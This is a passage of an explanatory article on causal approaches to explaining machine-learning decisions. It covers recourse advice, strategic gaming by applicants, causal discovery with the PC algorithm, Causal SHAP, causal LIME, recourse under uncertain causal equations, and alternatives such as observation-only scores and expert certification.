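A company can also change its model instead of its advice. Ignoring every effect of the target would prevent much of the gaming, but it could make predictions worse, since symptoms and similar signs are often highly informative. In July 2026, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues published *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, which looks for models that remain accurate after people respond to them. The model gives each person a score w · x, and the recommended action a maximises

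w · (x + change in x caused by a) − cost(a) / κ

A larger κ makes actions easier, so people respond more strongly. A causal graph determines how each action affects the other features and the target. The lender retrains the model on the altered data and repeats the process until the weights w stop changing, at which point the model is stable.

The researchers used simulated loan applications with seven features and the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. On both datasets, the stronger the responses, the larger an ordinary model's error was relative to the stable model's. A lender that ignores the effects of its advice therefore ends up with a less accurate model. Full retraining on the simulated data never reached a stable model when κ was 5, 10 or 15, while a method that adjusts the weights in small steps made steady progress.

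The clients in Taiwan had received no advice, so their responses come entirely from the assumed graph and costs. Avasarala and colleagues also replaced the record of who defaulted with probabilities from a logistic regression on the same features, which makes the target much more regular than real defaults. They write that accounting for causal responses reduces the incentive to game, but they report prediction errors, convergence and the size of people's actions, not the amount of gaming. Their convergence proof covers only values of κ below about 10⁻⁸, which correspond to far weaker responses than those in the experiments.

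### When a plain counterfactual is enough

Some people only want the current decision reversed. A programmer who needs a job this month has no time for a degree, and in the skill simulation, changing a GitHub profile got a favorable decision from the existing model every time, with a small fraction of the effort. If the company decides before it retrains the model, the programmer is unaffected when the advice later stops working. But König and colleagues argued in 2022 that an employer who guarantees the result of such advice commits itself to misjudging people, and that advice without a guarantee is worth less to the person who follows it.

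Other people are already qualified, but the model misclassifies them. In the small hospital example, 5% of the visitors with symptoms were not infected, and for them the cough drops led to the right decision. A self-taught programmer who has never published any code is in a similar position. Putting real work on GitHub would change only an effect of their skill, but it would give the model accurate evidence of that skill. Improvement-focused advice might be to go to university, because the method estimates their skill from the same features that produced the model's error.

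Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what the model did, even if they cannot change the features it used. The 2022 paper gives the example of a person refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with a high risk of Covid. They cannot change their country of origin, but a counterfactual showing that a different one would have lowered their predicted risk gives them grounds for a complaint. This counterfactual has to be true to the model, as Janzing and colleagues require of explanations in general, and a search limited to features that people can change would miss it.

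Gaming is not always wrong. Miller and colleagues cite an argument that it can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over the rules used to judge them, and König and colleagues accept that it may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. In their 2021 paper, König and colleagues suggest that companies explain the model to anyone who asks, but guarantee a favourable decision only to people who follow advice that improves the target.

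## Whether the missing causal knowledge can be supplied

Causal Shapley values, cc-Shapley and improvement-focused advice all need a causal graph, and some versions also need the equations. Few banks or hospitals have either. They can try to learn a graph from their data, allow for errors in an approximate one, or choose an explanation that doesn't need one.

### Karimi's two theorems

Karimi argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the standard that could settle their disputes, the true causal model of the system. The argument covers six questions:

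- What explains the distribution of the data?
- Which underlying factors generate the data?
- How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
- How do its internal mechanisms work?
- Why did it make a particular decision?
- Why would the decision have differed for another input?

The first theorem is that anyone who has the true structural causal model can answer all six questions accurately and completely, provided that the graph has no cycles and there are no hidden confounders. The second is that anyone whose causal model differs from the true one, in an equation or in the noise distribution, will get at least one of the six questions wrong.

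Much of this follows from Karimi's definition of an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches what the true causal model predicts. Under that definition, the true model gives correct answers almost automatically. The necessity theorem restates the definition together with an assumption that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions.

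The theorem also doesn't show that any single question requires the whole causal model. An auditor can find out whether a program uses gender by changing that entry and rerunning the program, without knowing what gender affects in the world. Karimi's proof lists reverse causation, from Y to X, among the obstacles to learning how a model turns inputs into outputs. Reverse causation is an obstacle to learning about the target, but a program's output cannot cause the inputs it was computed from.

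Karimi replies to the charge of tautology that the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error, is also an ideal that people rarely have, yet it gives developers something to approximate. This is a fair defence of the definition, which at least establishes what would make an explanation wrong. But developers can test two classifiers on new cases to see which is closer to the ideal, and no such test exists for counterfactual answers about a particular person.

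Karimi also accepts that correlation-based scores may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal knowledge required depends on the user's aim. This weaker claim is more convincing than the theorems.

### Why data often cannot fix the graph

The earlier example with two normally distributed inputs produced the same data whether X₁ caused X₂ or X₂ caused X₁. An analyst could not tell which was true even with unlimited data, because means, variances and covariances completely determine a joint normal distribution, and they were the same in both cases.

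A third variable sometimes helps. The PC algorithm, a widely used method of causal discovery, works as follows:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent, either outright or with some set of other variables held fixed.
3. Look for two unlinked variables with a common neighbour that was not in the set that separated them. The neighbour is a collider, so both arrows point to it.
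4. Orient any remaining link if the opposite direction would create another collider or a cycle.

In the glucose example, breakfast and diabetes are independent, so step 2 removes the link between them without holding the glucose reading fixed. Step 3 then correctly points both arrows at the reading. The algorithm does worse with rain, wet roads and braking distances. Rain and braking distance become independent once the wetness of the road is fixed, so wetness is not a collider. The data fit a chain from rain to braking distance, the same chain reversed, and a fork that starts from wetness, so the algorithm leaves both links without a direction, even though people know which structure is right.

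The noise can also reveal which variable causes the other. Suppose X₁ is −1, 0 or 1, and X₂ equals X₁ plus a noise term that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The noise has the same distribution whatever X₁ is. In the reverse direction, X₂ = 2 implies that X₁ = 1, but if X₂ = 0, X₁ could be −1 or 1, so the noise would have to depend on X₂. A method that assumes independent noise therefore correctly infers that X₁ causes X₂. This doesn't work when the relationship is linear and both the variables and the noise are normally distributed.

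Such methods also rely on assumptions that cannot be fully checked from the data. PC assumes that no causal effects cancel exactly and that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones. If a hidden cause links two inputs, PC may output an arrow between them.

### Explanations built on a learned graph

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies PC to the inputs and the target together. It then uses a second algorithm, IDA, to estimate the strength of each arrow by regression across the graphs consistent with PC's output. To calculate the effect Wⱼ of input j on the target, the method multiplies the average strengths of the arrows along each directed path from j to the target, then adds up these products. It multiplies input j's causal Shapley contribution by |Wⱼ| / Σ|Wₖ| and rescales the results so that they add up to the usual total.

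In one simulation, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also led people to drink more coffee, which had no effect on cancer. The benchmark was ordinary SHAP applied to a model with only the two true causes.

| Input | Benchmark | Causal SHAP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 5.35 | 3.24 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Coffee | Not included | 0.00 | 1.95 |

The PC algorithm recovered the graph, but this was an easy case. Smoking and stress are independent causes of both coffee drinking and cancer, so both effects are colliders and the data determine the direction of every arrow. The arrows in the second simulation, about heart disease, are equally easy to orient.

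The infection example would be harder. The infection causes both blood readings, which are independent once its severity is fixed, so PC would leave both links undirected. Some of the graphs PC allows have an arrow from a reading to the infection, so averaging over the graphs would wrongly assign a causal effect to both readings.

The multipliers also do not depend on the model being explained. Coffee would score zero even if it were the only input the model used, so an auditor cannot rely on Causal SHAP to find out which inputs a model uses.

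On two real medical datasets, Ng and colleagues added inputs in order of importance and measured how well the model predicted at each step. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP and the best alternative, a conditional Shapley method, both scored 0.859 on the first dataset. On the second, Causal SHAP scored 0.627 and KernelSHAP scored 0.626. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs, and a method scores higher on this test by ranking predictive inputs first, whether or not they are causes.

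The causality-aware version of LIME by Cinquini and Guidotti uses a learned causal graph to generate more realistic artificial rows. It assumes that each input is a possibly non-linear function of its causes plus independent noise, with no hidden confounders. It draws new values for some of the inputs that have no causes in the graph, then recalculates the inputs that depend on them. In their loan example, education changes only if age does. This rules out 24-year-olds with doctorates, but it also prevents the method from varying education alone.

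On data about red wines, the simple model accounted for 68% of the variation in the classifier's outputs, compared with 49% for ordinary LIME and 63% for a version that generated realistic rows with a neural network instead of a graph. The researchers scored each method on its own artificial rows. The causality-aware rows tended to lie closer to the case, which may have made them easier for a linear model to fit. The researchers also checked that the rows resembled real data, but this cannot confirm that the graph's arrows are correct, because in the example with two normal inputs, both directions generate the same rows.

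Tables that mix numbers and categories cause another difficulty. If every ticket class on a ship has its own yes-or-no column, the columns always add up to 1, and a standard test of independence fails. In *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) run a variant of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden confounders twice, once without the first category's column and once without the last's. They then merge the two graphs by what they call majority voting, but they keep any link that appears in either graph.

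Salgado and colleagues tried this on records of 891 Titanic passengers and required every arrow between survival and another variable to point to survival. That is reasonable for a shipwreck, but if the outcome were a disease, the same rule would treat every symptom as a possible cause. The method identified sex, ticket class and age as the main causes of survival, in agreement with SHAP and a decision tree. But SHAP and the decision tree use associations, so this agreement cannot show that the arrows are right. Salgado and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method against a known graph.

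None of these three studies measures how much a wrong graph harms an explanation. A test of causal integrated gradients did, and reversed arrows lowered the method's accuracy much more than false extra arrows. Karimi lists the general question of how errors in causal discovery affect explanations among those still open.

### Recourse without the true equations

Even a correct graph does not guarantee that advice will work for a particular person. Suppose half of all applicants pass a skills test, whether or not they have taken a preparatory course. The course may make no difference to anyone, or it may make everyone who would have failed pass and everyone who would have passed fail. A randomized trial would find a pass rate of 50% with and without the course in both cases. But if an applicant who failed without the course then took it, they would fail again in the first case and pass in the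 second.

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) uses a three-variable example of this kind to prove that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true structural equations. This holds whatever the amount or type of data. Even the true equations may not be enough, because a person's features don't always reveal the noise that applied to that person.

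They propose two substitutes, both of which require a known graph and no hidden confounders:

- **Averaging over equations:** Assume that each feature is an unknown function of its causes plus normal noise. Average over the functions that fit the data to estimate the likely results for this person.
- **Averaging over similar people:** Make no assumption about the form of the equations. Estimate the average result for people who share all the features that the action cannot affect.

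Both methods can also include a safety margin by requiring the average predicted score after the action to exceed the lender's threshold by a chosen number of standard deviations.

The researchers tested the methods on simulated loan applications with seven features. The table shows how often a linear classifier approved applicants who followed the advice. The cost is the size of the recommended change as a percentage of the features' range.

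| Basis for the advice | Approved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Best-fitting linear equations | 19% | 15.4 |
| Best-fitting flexible equations | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The failures probably occur because the least demanding action only just reaches the threshold, so even a small error in the equations can make it fall short. With a random forest as the classifier, advice based on linear equations worked 94% of the time. The two substitutes are more reliable but require people to do more. The second also identifies what works on average for similar people, which may not work for this applicant.

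Karimi and colleagues gave every method the correct graph, so these results show the harm of wrong equations but not of wrong arrows in the graph. They also counted approval by the model as success, even if the applicant had not become more likely to repay.

### Doing without a graph

Other approaches avoid the need for a causal graph by giving up some of the questions that a graph could answer.

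| Approach | Assumption it drops | Question it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for groups of related inputs | Inputs in a group can vary separately | Which input in the group matters? |
| What-if tests on complete cases | Software can fill in the other inputs | Which changes would really occur together? |
| Scores from observed cases only | Outputs for artificial cases are informative | What would the model return if an input changed? |
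| Expert checks instead of explanations | Users must understand a model to rely on it | Why did this person get this decision? |

The Bank of England staff who ran the large simulation recommend grouping correlated inputs. In the wage example, shuffling age and years in work together keeps each person's age matched with their years in work, so it never produces someone who started work before birth. If the groups are independent, marginal and conditional Shapley values give each group the same score. If the groups are still related, the two scores differ again, as they did in the mortgage example. Grouping also doesn't show which way causation runs. The two blood tests for infection would have a joint score of 2/3, even though changing both readings would not cure anyone.

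In a what-if test, the analyst chooses a value for every input and runs the model. The applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 needs salary plus five times savings to reach $225,000. The analyst may not know how much of a raise the applicant would save, but can try several possibilities. With a $10,000 raise, the total is $210,000 if the applicant saves none of it, $217,500 if they save 15%, and $225,000 if they save 30%. A $25,000 raise is enough as long as savings do not fall. The applicant can probably predict their own saving better than any graph fitted to other customers can. Karimi similarly suggests letting users correct approximate causal models. But what-if tests do not rank the inputs, and they show the lender's decision rather than the chance of repayment.

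### Using only observed cases

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, score inputs by how well they predict a model's output on cases it has already processed. For every set J of known inputs, the method approximates the output as

f(x) ≈ F( G + Σ over j in J of gⱼ(xⱼ) )

Here G is a constant, and F is the identity for numerical outputs and converts the sum to a probability for yes-or-no decisions. The score of input j is gⱼ(xⱼ). While learning the functions gⱼ, the software hides inputs at random so that each function remains useful when others are missing.

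The method never runs the explained model on an artificial case. This protects it from discriminatory models built to look fair under SHAP and LIME. In ten experiments with such models, it ranked the sensitive input first in at least 89% of explanations. SHAP and LIME did so in at most 5%, with one exception.

It also suits auditors who can see a system's decisions but cannot run it. They often train a second model to imitate the system and then explain the imitation. In an audit of Amazon's product rankings, Rawal and colleagues found that imitations with similar accuracy had different SHAP explanations. Their own method, which needed no imitation, gave high importance to whether a product was an Amazon brand and whether Amazon itself sold it. These two facts therefore help to predict the rankings, but Amazon's system might instead use something correlated with them, such as delivery speed.

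Suppose each input is hidden half the time and the functions gⱼ are linear. In the earlier example, the model is f = x₁ and the two standard normal inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The scores at (1, 1) are then 0.75 for x₁ and 0.56 for x₂, although the model ignores x₂. As with conditional Shapley values, an auditor cannot tell from these scores which input the model reads.

Rawal and colleagues also altered a diabetes dataset so that age was uncorrelated with the disease. Their method gave age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. They conclude that their method is better suited to scientific discovery. But it can still give importance to suppressors. In the example with X₁ = Y − X₂ and f = x₁ + x₂, minimizing the squared error with each input hidden half the time gives weights of 4/7 for X₁ and 2/7 for X₂, the suppressor. The weight of X₂ approaches zero only if the software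 hides nearly all the inputs nearly all the time. The additive form also misses effects that inputs have only in combination, so both light switches in the hallway example would score zero.

### Checking outputs instead of explaining them

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), including Karimi and Haufe, argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* for giving up explanations produced after the fact to make users trust an opaque model. They mainly criticize explanations of neural networks and language models, and they still see a use for the same tools in debugging. They argue that an account of a complex model simple enough for most users to understand would not be faithful to the model. In their view, causal methods would not fix this because they need assumptions and experiments that are hard to provide for such models.

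They want qualified experts to test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify the systems that pass. They compare such systems to acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works.

They also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. The 9.1-point drop combines the effects of the biased advice and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations themselves did harm. The study is better evidence that explanations cannot replace checking the system's accuracy.

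Certification would not tell a rejected applicant what to change or give them grounds to contest the decision. It also would not remove the need for causal knowledge. A bank cannot directly check its predictions for the applicants it turned away. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk would have passed a test against past outcomes. An expert could foresee the danger of sending those patients home only by knowing why they had survived.
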